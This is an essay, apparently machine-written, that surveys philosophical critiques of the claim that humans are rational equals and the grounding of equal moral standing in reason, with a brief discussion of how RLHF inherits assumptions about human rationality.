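# Are Humans Rational Equals? Critiques of the Assumption and What They Mean for Moral Rules in Machines

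## The assumption and the theories that rely on it

The idea that humans are rational equals is a common starting point in moral and political philosophy, economics and machine ethics, the field concerned with building moral rules into artificial systems. On this view, people can reason, form aims and act on them, and nobody is by nature more morally important than anyone else. Many writers also hold that people are equals because they can reason. Critics of the idea include philosophers who doubt that an ability people have in unequal amounts could make them equals, and psychologists and economists who have recorded systematic errors in how people choose. Computer scientists have also asked what happens when a system learns values from people on the assumption that they choose well.

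The phrase "rational equals" runs together three claims:

- the rationality claim: people choose and judge rationally;
- basic equality: all, or nearly all, humans have the same moral standing, whatever their abilities or conduct;
- the grounding claim: people have equal standing because they are rational.

Someone can drop the rationality claim and keep basic equality. *Two Concepts of Basic Equality* (Kirby, 2017) quotes the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, who held that the happiness of "the most helpless pauper" makes up as large a part of the general happiness as that of the richest citizen. How well the pauper reasons doesn't affect that sum. One can also accept the rationality claim and reject basic equality. For example, an economist could model a master and a slave as equally consistent choosers, but the model would not settle whether the slave's interests count. Someone who believes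 people are equals because God made them in his image can agree that people reason well but reject the grounding claim.

The one logical connection between these claims is that anyone who denies basic equality must also deny the grounding claim, since nothing can explain an equality that does not exist. Someone can deny that people reason well and still accept the grounding claim, if moral standing depends on having the capacity to reason, however badly one uses it.

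### Standing, agency and equality

A being has moral standing, also called "moral status", when it counts morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an animal, which has standing if there is some moral reason to spare it suffering for its own sake, whatever the effect on anyone else. Some philosophers allow degrees of standing. The highest degree brings a very strong presumption against interference, so that nobody may kill such a being even to save several others like it. Most non-philosophers place all conscious humans from infancy onwards in that top group, including people with severe cognitive impairments, and leave most animals out. According to the same entry, no existing theory fully accounts for that pattern.

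A being can have moral standing without being a moral agent. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a moral agent as a being capable of understanding right and wrong. A newborn cannot do this but still has moral standing.

Equal standing does not require equal treatment. Christiano explains in *Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism* that a wrongdoer may deserve punishment and still have the same basic standing as everyone else, because the same general principles determine what the guilty and the innocent deserve. A parent may favour her own child without thinking that other children matter less. Kirby also distinguishes basic equality from equality of income or opportunity, and from its basis, the non-moral fact that makes people equals. Candidates for that basis include rational capacity, empathy and membership of the human species.

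The grounding claim bases moral standing on rational capacity. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that most of the properties philosophers propose as a source of standing come in degrees. Defenders of the grounding claim must therefore explain how people who reason unequally well can have equal standing. One option is to base standing on a range property, in this case the all-or-nothing property of reasoning well enough.

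### Equal worth and equal authority

Kirby mainly argues that "all humans are equals" has two meanings. The first is equal worth, which means that each person's good has the same moral significance. The second is equal authority, which means that nobody is by nature under anyone else's command. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's happiness, giving each person's the same weight, relies on equal worth. John Locke wrote that all men are equal by nature and explained that he meant equality "in respect of jurisdiction or dominion one over another", which is equal authority.

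Equal worth and equal authority can conflict. Suppose a wise and kindly ruler could run people's lives better than they would. If all that matters is that each person's good counts the same, the ruler has a strong case for taking over. Someone who starts from equal authority would object even if everyone lived better under the ruler. Kirby concludes that equal authority is nearly impossible to justify within a theory founded on equal worth. That may be too strong, since a utilitarian can answer that people usually know their own good best, or that rulers abuse their power. But both answers rest on factual claims, and the first makes equal authority depend on how well people choose.

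Evidence of bad reasoning therefore threatens the two kinds of equality to different degrees. It does not threaten equal worth, at least in Bentham's version, because a foolish person's pain hurts as much as a wise person's. But people have long used such evidence against equal authority. Plato and Aristotle thought that those who best knew the ends of life should rule. Some religious dissenters of the early modern period, including the English Levellers, replied that God had given every person reason and expected each to follow it. Today's political liberals, who look for principles of government that people with rival ideas of the good life could share, mostly avoid both arguments. According to Kirby, they do not claim that governing oneself is good for a person, so a long record of poor choices would not refute them.

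The distinction matters in practice for machines. A system that divides scarce medicine among patients has to settle how much each patient's good counts, while one that could override a patient's refusal of the medicine raises the question of who has the authority to decide.

### What rational choice requires

In ordinary speech a rational person is one who responds well to reasons. Economists and decision theorists usually mean something narrower: a rational chooser has consistent preferences and acts on them. Their standard account of risky choice is expected utility theory. A rational agent weighs the value, or utility, of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest sum. For an option whose outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the sum is

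EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which one can represent a person's preferences as maximising such a sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four. One of them, continuity, keeps preferences suitably sensitive to probabilities. The other three recur throughout the debate about human rationality:

- Completeness: a person can compare any two options, ranking one higher or both the same. Someone who cannot rank "two more people learn to read" against "two more people live to sixty" violates it.
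- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle. Someone who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries must prefer cherries to strawberries.
- Independence: whatever two gambles have in common should make no difference to the choice between them. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin toss for tea or nothing to a coin toss for coffee or nothing.

All three have critics. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, since a person may have no view. A well-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a small fee for each swap around the circle, and will end up with the original item and less money.

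In the 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais devised a case in which many people's choices violate independence. In one version, a person chooses between $2,400 whichever of 100 lottery tickets is drawn and a gamble that pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 and $2,400 on the other 66. Many people take the sure $2,400. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, and many of the same people choose the larger prize. Preferring the sure $2,400 implies that 0.34u($2,400) is greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0). Preferring the larger prize in the altered lottery implies the opposite, so no set of utilities fits both choices. Yet many people who find independence compelling in the abstract don't think it is irrational to choose this way.

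Meeting every condition would not by itself give a person any particular moral standing. Utilities of this kind rank one person's options and, without further assumptions, cannot be compared between people. Two travellers may rank the same three holidays identically and accept the same gambles among them, even if the holidays range from terrible to wonderful for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. Weighing one traveller's interests against the other's therefore requires a rule that these utilities do not provide.

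### Description, idealisation and requirement

Theorists use the rationality assumption in three ways. As a description, it is a claim about how people in fact choose. As an idealisation, it is a simplification that theorists know to be false but adopt for the sake of an argument. As a requirement, it sets a standard for how people ought to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) distinguishes the choices people are disposed to make from those they ought to be disposed to make. Records of behaviour can refute a description directly. To discredit an idealisation, a critic has to show that the simplification changes the conclusion. A requirement is not refuted when people violate it, however often they do, but it is doubtful if nobody could comply with it.

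Economists use expected utility theory to explain, predict and prescribe choices, according to Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Few economists regard the basic conditions on preference as universal truths, according to the textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. Some think the conditions are good approximations, with random deviations, and others use them as a benchmark. The chapter also gives the standard defence of the conditions as norms, which is that people's failures to follow a rule don't discredit it, just as mistakes in arithmetic don't discredit arithmetic. That defence works better for transitivity than for the full set of conditions. Herbert Simon argued that people with limited time and information may do well to use shortcuts, even though these will sometimes lead them to an inferior option.

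In *Leviathan*, Hobbes described people as roughly equal in power, because the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or in alliance with others. He also held that every voluntary act aims at some good to the person who does it. He argued that people are equal in prudence, which comes from experience, but he excluded science, which "very few have". This equality gives people equal hope of getting what they want, and so makes them enemies, but it does not give them moral standing. Without a common power over them, nothing they do to each other is unjust. Moral rules come later, as terms of peace that self-interested people have reason to accept.

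Contract theory is the family of views on which moral rules are those that suitably placed parties would agree to. Its Hobbesian branch starts from the assumption that the parties are roughly equal in power. In *Contractarianism*, a recent defence of this branch, Moehler warns that rational choice theory has no moral content of its own. The conclusions depend on the situation in which the theorist places the choosers, including how equal they are and what interests they share. A bargain struck without rough equality of power may therefore look very different.

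Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, gave contract theory its best-known modern form. He asked which principles free and rational people would choose if none of them knew their class, talents or aims in life. The theory relies on rationality in two places. First, the imagined parties are rational in the economist's sense of taking effective means to given ends. They are an idealisation, so experiments on gambling errors barely affect this part of the theory. Second, Rawls treated real people as moral persons, who have a conception of their own good and a capacity for a sense of justice, and he based their equality on their similarity in these two respects. A human being who will never have a sense of justice is a harder case for the theory, because that person lacks the basis for equality.

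Kant treated reason as a requirement. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, he wrote that imperatives express how the moral law relates to an imperfect will, such as the human one. "Ought" would have no place for a divine will, which would follow the law anyway. Kant's theory therefore allows for human failure. He found the dignity of humans, and of any other rational beings, in autonomy, the capacity to give oneself the moral law. Scholars disagree about which kind of equality this supports. Kirby thinks authority over oneself comes first in Kant and dignity follows from it. Christiano associates the Kantian tradition with the view that reason gives its possessor a worth that calls for respect. On either reading, people who reason badly keep their dignity as long as they have the capacity.

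### Where machines inherit the assumption

Moral philosophers have mostly written for human agents, often without saying so. Charisi and colleagues ask what happens to a moral theory when an artificial agent takes the human's place. They also describe two routes to moral behaviour in machines, drawn from earlier work by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. Designers can choose an ethical theory and turn it into rules (top-down), or a system can learn right and wrong from examples (bottom-up).

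The rationality assumption can enter a machine's moral rules whether designers derive the rules from a theory or have the machine learn from human choices. A designer who works top-down from contract theory has to ask what rational parties would agree to, and so adopts the theorist's idealisation of the parties as rational, along with whatever the theorist assumed about their equality. A designer who has the machine learn from human choices relies on a description of how people choose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers use those judgements to train the model further. To turn these comparisons into a measure of what people value, developers commonly adopt the noisy-rationality model, in which people usually pick the option they value more but make random errors.

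The bottom-up case is more vulnerable to evidence about how people reason. If people's errors are systematic, a machine that treats them as random noise can learn the errors as if they were values. The machine also needs a rule for combining the judgements of people who disagree, and the assumption that each person is a noisy maximiser does not provide one.

### How facts bear on a moral claim

No experiment can by itself refute the statement that people have equal standing. The statement concerns how people ought to count, and no observation of how they behave contradicts it. Facts come in through the arguments that people give for it. Here is a simple version of the grounding claim, set out as an argument:

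1. Every adult can reason at least to a certain level.
2. Everyone who can reason to that level has the same moral standing.
3. Therefore every adult has the same moral standing.

A psychologist could show that some adults fall below the required level of reasoning. The argument would then fail, though its conclusion might still be true for another reason, such as that people can suffer. Evidence that adults often choose inconsistently would not refute the argument, because people can have an ability and fail to use it. The claim that this level of reasoning confers equal standing is a moral premise, which experiments cannot test.

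Some defences of equality depend much more heavily on facts. Christiano describes a utilitarian one, which he credits to Richard Arneson. It holds that we should treat everyone as an equal because nobody can reliably tell who is more rational, bias distorts such judgements, and people resent being ranked as inferiors. A reliable and unbiased test of reasoning would remove the first two reasons and leave only the resentment. Christiano objects that this defence gives up on equal standing as a fundamental moral idea.

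Philosophical argument can test whether reason could explain equal standing at all. Experiments on choice and moral judgement provide evidence about whether the rationality claim describes people accurately, but they bear on basic equality only when combined with premises like the one about adults' level of reasoning. Surveys can measure how many people believe in basic equality, but not whether they are right. Mathematical results show what a system can and cannot learn about people's values from their choices, given an assumption about how they choose. Tests of language models show how a finished system treats people, but don't settle how it should treat them.

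## Philosophical arguments on whether unequal reason can support equal standing

Defenders of the grounding claim usually want reason to explain why humans have higher standing than other animals, and also why no human has higher standing than another. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, noticed that the first explanation undermines the second. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, named this the Singer Problem. Its steps are:

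1. Humans have higher standing than other animals because they reason better.
2. The ability to reason comes in degrees, and some humans have more of it than others.
3. If better reasoning gives humans higher standing than animals, it also gives some humans higher standing than others.
4. Therefore humans do not all have the same standing.

Arneson compares the usual position to a moral theory which holds that taller is better but treats everyone over six feet as an equal, first-class citizen. The theory is consistent, but its adherents must explain why someone seven feet tall doesn't outrank someone who barely reaches six. Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, adds that the third step is only a presumption. A good reason could defeat it, but believers in equality have to find that reason.

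Singer avoids the problem by denying that reasoning confers standing. Any being that has experiences has interests, and comparable interests count the same whoever has them, so a rat's toothache matters as much as an equally painful toothache in a child. Arneson doubts that this gets rid of rank altogether. Singer can still favour humans in many conflicts, because a child who could learn arithmetic has a richer interest at stake than any a rat can have. But a genius presumably has richer interests than an ordinary person too. How much that matters depends on what makes a life good. If only pleasure counts, and pleasures differ only in size, the genius's interests get no extra weight, but if the greatest intellectual achievements far outweigh other satisfactions, most people's interests will count for very little. Arneson still considers it an advantage of utilitarianism that it doesn't need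 to sort beings into ranks.

### Variations, arbitrariness and exclusion

Most philosophers in this debate want to keep reason, or a similar ability, as the source of equal standing. Their critics raise three objections, which an example helps to distinguish. Suppose a perfect test of reasoning gives three beings scores of 40, 55 and 90, and under a theory, every being that scores at least 50 has full and equal standing.

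The variations objection concerns the beings at 55 and 90, who have equal standing even though they are 35 points apart. The being at 40 lacks that standing, though it is only 15 points below the being at 55. If 15 points can matter so much, why do 35 points not matter at all? How widely real people differ is a question for psychologists, but the objection requires only that they differ somewhat.

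Lipshitz (2018), in *A Defense of Basic Equality*, illustrates the objection with a story about Knowersville, a city where philosophers have identified beyond doubt the property that gives people standing, and entrepreneurs sell a cheap chip that measures it exactly. Professor Rush then proposes that citizens with more of the property should get more votes and better schools, and that rescuers should save them first. The citizens sense that something is wrong but can't say what. The chip rules out the reply that reason is too hard to measure. Lipshitz, who believes in basic equality, wants an answer to Rush that holds even if the property can be measured exactly.

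The arbitrariness objection is that a being that scores 49 hardly differs from one that scores 50, and no reason seems good enough to give only the second full standing. The usual reply is that the threshold is vague, like the line between short and tall people, and that this vagueness does no harm. Giacomo Floris and Dick Timmer reject this reply in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*. They define a threshold as arbitrary if nobody can justify placing it at one level rather than another, and as vague if, at some levels, there is no fact about which side a being is on. If the doubtful zone runs from 45 to 55, one can still ask why it begins at 45 rather than 44. A precautionary rule, such as giving doubtful beings the benefit of the doubt, helps those inside the zone but not a being just below it. Floris and Timmer add that vagueness is tolerable when little depends on it,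 as when parents tell a child to play outside until dark, but here a being's whole claim to equal treatment may depend on it.

The exclusion objection arises if the being at 40 is human. Infants score low on any such test, and some adults with severe cognitive disabilities always will. Bentham remarked that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. Killmister, in *Constructing Moral Equality*, explains why the objection is so hard to answer. A property that grounds equal standing has to be impressive enough to explain why that standing is high and common enough for every human to have it, but the more impressive the property is, the fewer humans have it.

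One reply is that infants have standing because they have the potential to reason. This doesn't cover people who will never reason well, and Kirby points out that it is hard to say what counts as potential, because with enough genetic engineering the fetus of any animal could develop the ability to reason.

Another reply bases equal standing on membership of the human species instead of reason. Robert Nozick suggested that members of any species may favour their own, as parents favour their own children. Arneson objects that this only permits humans to favour each other, while a defender of equality needs to show that they have a duty to. If favouring one's own kind were a duty, a Martian who would rather save ten ordinary humans than one demented Martian would have to let the humans die. Nozick also suggested that the moral difference between humans and animals might lie in an intricate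 pattern that nobody can state briefly. Arneson replies that a racist could say the same about races.

Answering one objection can leave the others unanswered. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 35 would admit the being at 40, but it would not explain why beings at 55 and 90 count the same, and someone would then have to justify 35.

### Range properties

Rawls replied to the variations objection with the idea of a range property, which he illustrated with a circle. Points inside a circle lie at different distances from its centre, but all are equally inside it. Similarly, people may differ in their sense of justice and in their ability to form a conception of the good, but all who have both to a minimum degree are equally within the range. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, reports wide agreement that this is one of the most promising replies.

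The circle shows that people who differ in one property can be exactly equal in another, but not which property matters morally. Points inside the circle still lie at different distances from the centre, and a critic can ask why standing should depend on being inside rather than on that distance. Lipshitz gives a parallel example. A protester complains that a billionaire has vastly more money, and the billionaire's spokesman answers that there is no inequality because both have money. The spokesman has found a real similarity but has given the protester no reason to ignore the difference.

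Arneson makes the same complaint against Rawls. A sense of justice combines a willingness to act fairly with an ability to work out what fairness requires, and people have more or less of each. Rawls stipulates that differences above the minimum do not affect standing, but he never says where the minimum is. Arneson also considers a very thick threshold, with a wide band of near-persons between clear persons and clear non-persons. The difference between those two groups would then be undeniably important. But the gap between the least reflective person and the wisest saint may be as large or larger, and Arneson can find no mistake in the claim that it matters just as much.

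According to Lipshitz, a successful version would need a property that gives beings standing and that rises with reasoning ability up to a certain level, then stays flat. People above that level would have exactly the same amount of the property, so treating them as equals would not require overlooking anything. The defender must then say what the property is and why it levels off.

### Opacity respect

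Carter (2011), in *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, offers a reason for ignoring differences above the threshold. On this account, which Carter calls opacity respect, we respect people by attending to what they outwardly do as agents and not looking into the abilities behind it. The being at 90 is a better reasoner than the being at 55, but anyone who treats them differently for that reason fails to respect them as persons. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, stresses that we can decline to act on these differences without denying that they exist.

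In Kirby's reconstruction, the argument for this form of respect starts from praise, blame and resentment, which people direct at each other because they regard one another as responsible agents. If we looked too closely at the processes behind a person's choices, we would see only those processes and no longer see a responsible agent to praise or blame.

Kirby doubts this, citing the common-law defence of provocation. A court that accepts the defence has examined how far the accused lost self-control. It reduces the crime from murder to manslaughter but still holds the accused responsible. Christopher Bennett has replied on Carter's behalf that such inquiries respect defendants because they settle what each defendant can be said to have done. Kirby agrees but thinks this counts against Carter, since the court shows that respect by examining the defendant's self-control.

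Kirby's other objection raises the variations problem again. Even if everyone above the threshold is owed some opacity respect, they may not all be owed it equally. If the point is to protect agency, the duty might well be stronger towards those who have more of it.

Christopher Nathan has objected that the account would forbid ordinary judgements of other people's abilities. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, responds by distinguishing two versions. In the first, only the state owes citizens opacity respect. In the second, individuals must not look into each other's most basic capacities as agents, and the state must also ignore certain less basic ones. Both versions allow much everyday assessment, such as a teacher's marking.

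Opacity respect works better as a rule of conduct than as an explanation of equality. It tells officials how to treat people who have passed the threshold, but someone has to assess a being's capacities to learn whether it has passed. Arneson criticises a related argument in Kant, that nobody can be sure of anyone's inner motives. He says this uncertainty might make it reasonable to act as if people were equals, but it doesn't show that they are.

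### Bare properties

According to Kirby, most of Rawls's successors have switched without noticing from range properties to what Kirby calls bare properties. Being more than ten metres long is a range property, while having some length is a bare property. Both are all-or-nothing, but only a range property requires someone to choose a cutoff.

The switch seems to solve the arbitrariness problem. Christiano, for instance, holds that only rational beings can reflect on the norms that govern what they do and believe. Suppose a being can do some of this reflection if its general reasoning ability is above 50, and none if it is below. The number 50 would then not be an arbitrary choice, because a new capacity appears there, as ice appears when water reaches its freezing point.

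Kirby objects that this only moves the problem, because the new capacity also comes in degrees. The being at 55 can reflect on norms a little, and the being at 90 can do so very well. If the capacity to reflect is important enough to give a being a right not to be used merely as a means, why doesn't a greater capacity give a stronger right? One could conclude that everyone has some such right without concluding that everyone's right is equally strong.

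Floris and Timmer doubt that the approach even solves the arbitrariness problem. Chemists can explain why water freezes at the temperature it does, but philosophers have no comparable account of the point at which a creature first has any autonomy. Measuring brains won't provide that account, because the dispute is over which abilities, and how much of each, a creature needs to have any autonomy at all.

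Arneson had raised a similar difficulty for Kantians. Many of them hold that the capacity to set ends for oneself does not come in degrees, so a person who can set only humble ends has it as fully as anyone else. Arneson imagines a creature that sets an end three times in its life, once a decade, and each time the end is lunch. It has the capacity to set ends, but few would call it a person. We are impressed instead by people's ability to choose sensible ends, at a reasonable pace, in response to complicated considerations, and people have that ability to different degrees.

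A Kantian may reply that dignity lies in the will, understood as the ability to do what one thinks right, however poor one's judgement. Arneson answers that people's genes and upbringing make this easier for some than for others, and that the ability even to try varies in the same way. It is also doubtful that a strong will always has worth, since a person whose conscience is always wrong will do less harm if they are weak-willed.

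Tom Parr and Adam Slavny base equality on the capacity for a conception of the good, which a person has if she can form, revise and pursue beliefs about the good by thinking critically. People exercise this capacity with varying skill, but Parr and Slavny argue that their standing comes from a weighty interest in authoring their own lives. A person who deliberates badly exercises the capacity just as much as one who deliberates well. A woman who makes a foolish marriage, for example, has still made her own choice. This account is more persuasive than a bare threshold because it explains why differences in skill don't affect standing. Kirby replies that Parr and Slavny leave it to existing theories of self-authorship to explain how weighty this interest is, and that those theories assume what the critic disputes. Someone with a fuller and more self-critical conception of the good might have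 a greater interest in living by it.

Kirby's argument leaves open the possibility of a property that has no degrees at any level. Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons are beings who want some of their own desires, rather than others, to move them to act. For example, an addict may want his wish to stay sober to win out. A being either has such a want or doesn't. Arneson imagines a kind of deer that is ordinary except that, when in heat, it feels a momentary revulsion against its desire to graze. This deer meets Frankfurt's condition, but nobody would give it higher standing than other deer for that reason, so a property can be all-or-nothing and still be too trivial to confer standing.

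Lipshitz has further worries about all-or-nothing properties. A theorist can always measure a property on a two-point scale, but choosing that scale in order to make people equal would beg the question. And if one all-or-nothing property confers standing, beings without it have none, although most people think a dog has some. Lipshitz also reports a logical doubt raised by earlier writers: if two people cannot have a property unequally, perhaps it makes no sense to say that they have it equally. In 2018 Lipshitz was undecided about this doubt. In *Binary Properties as the Basis of Equality* (2024), Lipshitz rejects various arguments that the basis of equality must be something that could vary among humans but happens not to. That removes one objection to all-or-nothing properties but does not yet identify one important enough to be the basis of equality.

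### Equal relative potential

Kirby suggests using people's differences instead of ignoring them. The idea comes from a neglected passage by Herbert Spiegelberg, who thought the moral value of an effort depends on how much of one's available strength went into it. Kirby illustrates it with boxes. A box of one cubic metre and a box of a hundred hold very different amounts, but either can be half full or completely full. Let r be the most good a person is able to do and e the good that person actually does. Moral performance is then

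m = e / r

If people are scored by the fraction they do of the good they can do, someone who can do 10 units and does 5 scores 0.5, as does someone who can do 100 and does 50. Everyone who can do any good can reach any score from 0 to 1, so they all have an equal ability to do well by this measure, however unequal their talents.

This does give an exact equality that holds even if people's ability to reason is unequal, but it is hard to say why that equality should govern how others treat us. Kirby's tentative answer, offered as a direction for research, is that people equally able to perform well morally should, as far as possible, have an equal chance to make a difference in the world. That sounds more like an argument for equal opportunity than an explanation of why one person's pain counts as much as another's. Arneson's lunch-eater might also qualify, since it too can do its best with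 what it has.

### Equality without a shared ability

Some philosophers base equality on how people may treat each other rather than on an ability they share. Andrea Sangiovanni starts from the wrong of treating others as inferiors. This proposal is appealing because most people are surer that it is wrong to humiliate a slow learner than of any theory about thresholds of reason. But treating someone as an inferior can be wrong for reasons unrelated to equality. A believer in Professor Rush's ranking could agree that it is cruel to remind people of their place in it. People also differ in how vulnerable they are to humiliation, and a newborn may not be vulnerable to it at all, so the problems of variation and exclusion return unless something else explains why everyone has the same protection. Kirby thinks published criticism of the proposal is convincing.

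Killmister argues that equality is a status people confer on each other, much as they confer the status of eligible voter. The law sets the voting age at eighteen because people are usually mature enough by then and a line has to go somewhere, even though their minds don't change significantly on that birthday. Every eligible voter then gets one vote, regardless of intelligence. Killmister thinks that societies have constructed the social category "human" in a similar way. All members of the species *Homo sapiens* belong to it, and belonging gives them equal worth and the same basic rights. The evidence is human rights law and the fact that few people openly deny that all humans are equals. Even opponents of the Black Lives Matter movement mostly answered that all lives matter.

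If equal standing is a status people confer, none of the three objections applies. Members can differ without undermining that status, the agreed line needn't match a natural division, and the people who draw it can include everyone. The drawback is that people can withdraw what they have conferred. Killmister accepts this but compares equality to money, which also exists only by agreement and is very hard to abolish. Killmister also denies that the view is unfair to animals, since people can owe special things to their families without thinking their families superior.

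It is harder to explain where a conferred status gets its authority, which Killmister calls the most pressing question. Slave-owning societies also conferred statuses. If a slave was his master's equal, he was equal before his society agreed, so an account of what societies have agreed cannot explain his equality. Killmister writes for people who already believe in equality and does not claim to persuade sceptics.

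### Equality among persons, superiority over animals

The report of a few scores has so far relied on the assumption that standing jumps at the threshold. Floris and Timmer argue in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* that theories of standing need thresholds but cannot justify where they put them. They conclude that the jump should be small. On their moderate discontinuity view, two beings just on either side of the threshold may differ only moderately in standing. Any large difference between beings on opposite sides must come from their distance from the threshold.

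They use a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. On what they call the strong discontinuity view, a being at 4 has a standing of 4 while a being at 6 has a standing of 10. Floris and Timmer ask readers to imagine that the being at 4 is a dolphin, that the being at 6 is a three-year-old child, and that an adult scores 10. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The child and the dolphin are close to an arbitrary line, so the child's standing can be only moderately higher than the dolphin's.
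2. All persons are equals, so the adult's standing is the same as the child's.
3. Therefore the adult's standing is only moderately higher than the dolphin's.

Anyone who ranks an adult human far above a dolphin must also rank the adult far above a child. Proponents of this argument conclude that nobody can consistently believe both that persons are equals and that persons are greatly superior to animals. They would give up the belief in great superiority. A person's interest would still outweigh a dolphin's comparable interest, but people could no longer justify harming dolphins or great apes for entertainment or modest medical gains.

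The argument is strongest for animals near the line. A mouse is far below it and could still have much lower standing than any person, so the argument does not cover animals in general without a further premise about animals like the mouse. It also assumes that a step in standing must be small if nobody can justify its exact position. Legal age limits seem to be a counterexample, since a particular birthday can have large legal consequences. Floris and Timmer can reply that those limits are conventions, and that no convention can make a dolphin matter less. A defender of superiority might say that no animal scores anywhere near a human, so the line could go anywhere in the gap between them. But human children pass through the levels in that gap as they grow.

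### Denying equality

A few philosophers accept the conclusion of the Singer Problem. Husi does so in "Why We (Almost Certainly) Are Not Moral Equals", and Steinhoff has argued against equal respect and concern. Kirby describes their fallback position, which is that many rights people think of as egalitarian do not require equality. If so, much ordinary moral practice would survive. For example, everyone who can suffer may have a strong claim against torture, and a state can honour every such claim without deciding whether they are all equally strong.

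Basic equality is harder to give up when people's claims conflict. If two patients need the only dose of a drug, someone has to compare their claims, and a doctor who doesn't believe in basic equality has no principled objection to asking which patient reasons better. Similarly, Arneson believes his right to live as he chooses counts as much as anyone else's, although many people are cleverer and more disposed to be moral than he is.

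The sceptics can also question whether standing should rest on the capacity to reason. Suppose a mouse were born with human-level reasoning in one half of its brain and an unbreakable disposition never to use it. Arneson doubts that the unused ability would raise the mouse to human standing. Basing standing on use of the ability also threatens equality, because people use theirs to very different extents, and some use it to do evil. Lipshitz lists Kekes, McMahan and Steinhoff as writers who have considered actual virtue as a basis for standing, and all three deny or doubt that people are equals. Defenders of equality usually answer that virtue and vice change what a person deserves but not their basic standing. They then have to explain why having a capacity matters so much more than what one does with it.

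Shelly Kagan defends a graded view. As Floris and Timmer report it, any being with any autonomy has some rights, and the more autonomy it has, the stronger they are. Kagan objects to any sharp cutoff. Because the graded view needs no threshold, it is less vulnerable to the arbitrariness objection, and it accepts variations in autonomy instead of explaining them away. It also fits the common belief that an elephant matters more than a lizard. But it implies that a person with more autonomy has stronger rights than a person with less, which hardly anyone will accept. Kagan ends up recommending a few distinct levels of standing for practical reasons, and Floris and Timmer point out that levels need thresholds.

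### Three scores, and a fourth

The table compares the views by applying them to the same beings. It uses the earlier scores of 40, 55 and 90, with the threshold at 50, and adds a being that scores 500. Each figure is the weight a view gives to a comparable interest, such as avoiding an hour of the same pain. The figures are illustrative, since few of these philosophers give numbers. The curved version of the graded view uses the formula 100s / (s + 10), where s is the score, so standing rises with the score but more and more slowly.

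| View | 40 | 55 | 90 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer: equal interests count equally | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rawls's range property, or Carter's opacity respect | below 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Any capacity at all is enough | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moderate discontinuity, equal above the line | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Graded, straight line | 40 | 55 | 90 | 500 |
| Graded, curved | 80 | 85 | 90 | 98 |
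| Killmister's conferred status | 100 if human | 100 if human | 100 if human | 100 if human |

Singer's row assumes that all four beings can suffer, and the row below Rawls and Carter assumes that the being at 40 has at least a little of the relevant capacity. On Killmister's account, a nonhuman lacks this particular status but may still have some standing.

The last column relates to a debate about human enhancement, over whether people given vastly better minds by drugs or genetic changes would have higher standing than persons have now. Thomas Douglas calls this possibility supra-personal moral status. On the straight-line view, it would be real and alarming. A rescuer who could save either the being at 500 or five people at 90 would have to save the one, because five times 90 is 450. On the curved view, any two ordinary people would outweigh the enhanced being.

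By contrast, Allen Buchanan's theory gives a reason to think that enhanced beings would not have higher standing than ordinary adults. Buchanan bases standing on the capacity to take part in mutual accountability, by giving reasons to others and heeding theirs. Ordinary adults can already do this, so an enhanced being would join a relationship in which they are full members. But the enhanced being might do it far better, and then the variations objection applies again. On Jeff McMahan's account of killing, thresholds of psychological capacity separate beings into tiers, and it is worse to kill a being in the top tier than one in a lower tier. The idea of tiers does not rule out one above ours.

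The case is a good test of confidence in the threshold of 50. An enhanced being could propose a threshold of 300, say that everyone below it lacks some capacity the enhanced consider essential to a worthwhile life, and place all existing humans in the lower tier. Anyone who thinks this would be a mistake has to explain why the same reasoning was sound when humans applied it to dolphins.

### Whether equality needs a ground

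Anne Phillips, the political theorist who wrote *Unconditional Equals*, thinks egalitarians should stop looking for the property that makes people equal. In passages that Killmister quotes, Phillips calls the search chimerical and argues that philosophers' grounds for equality have excluded people as much as they have included them. Saying that people are equals because they share some natural characteristic invites discussion of who lacks it. If equality depends on reason, anyone who wants to exclude a despised group need only cast doubt on its members' reason. Phillips would have us treat equality as a commitment that we can put into practice without first finding a property that justifies it.

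History supports the warning, but it does not show that every justification of equality is dangerous, and Killmister thinks the trouble comes from appeals to inborn properties in particular. Jeremy Waldron raises a more basic problem. Even if equality is a decision, we must still be able to say which beings it is appropriate to make that decision about, and what about them makes sense of it. A club whose members treat each other as equals has equal social relations among its members, even if it refuses to admit women. If a woman complains, it is not enough for her to say that the members have made no commitment to her. She needs to be able to say that she was already their equal, which is a claim about basic equality. According to Kirby, Waldron's own account of what makes that claim true is ultimately religious.

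Killmister offers a partial answer to Waldron. The reasons for drawing a boundary can include what members of the species are typically like, even if some are not like that, and what would happen if the boundary were drawn elsewhere. Any attempt to divide the species into equals and non-equals would almost certainly end in tragedy, which is a strong reason to include everyone, regardless of how they score on a test of reasoning. But this explains why exclusion is dangerous without explaining why it wrongs the person excluded.

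## Philosophical arguments on agreements among rational and roughly equal parties

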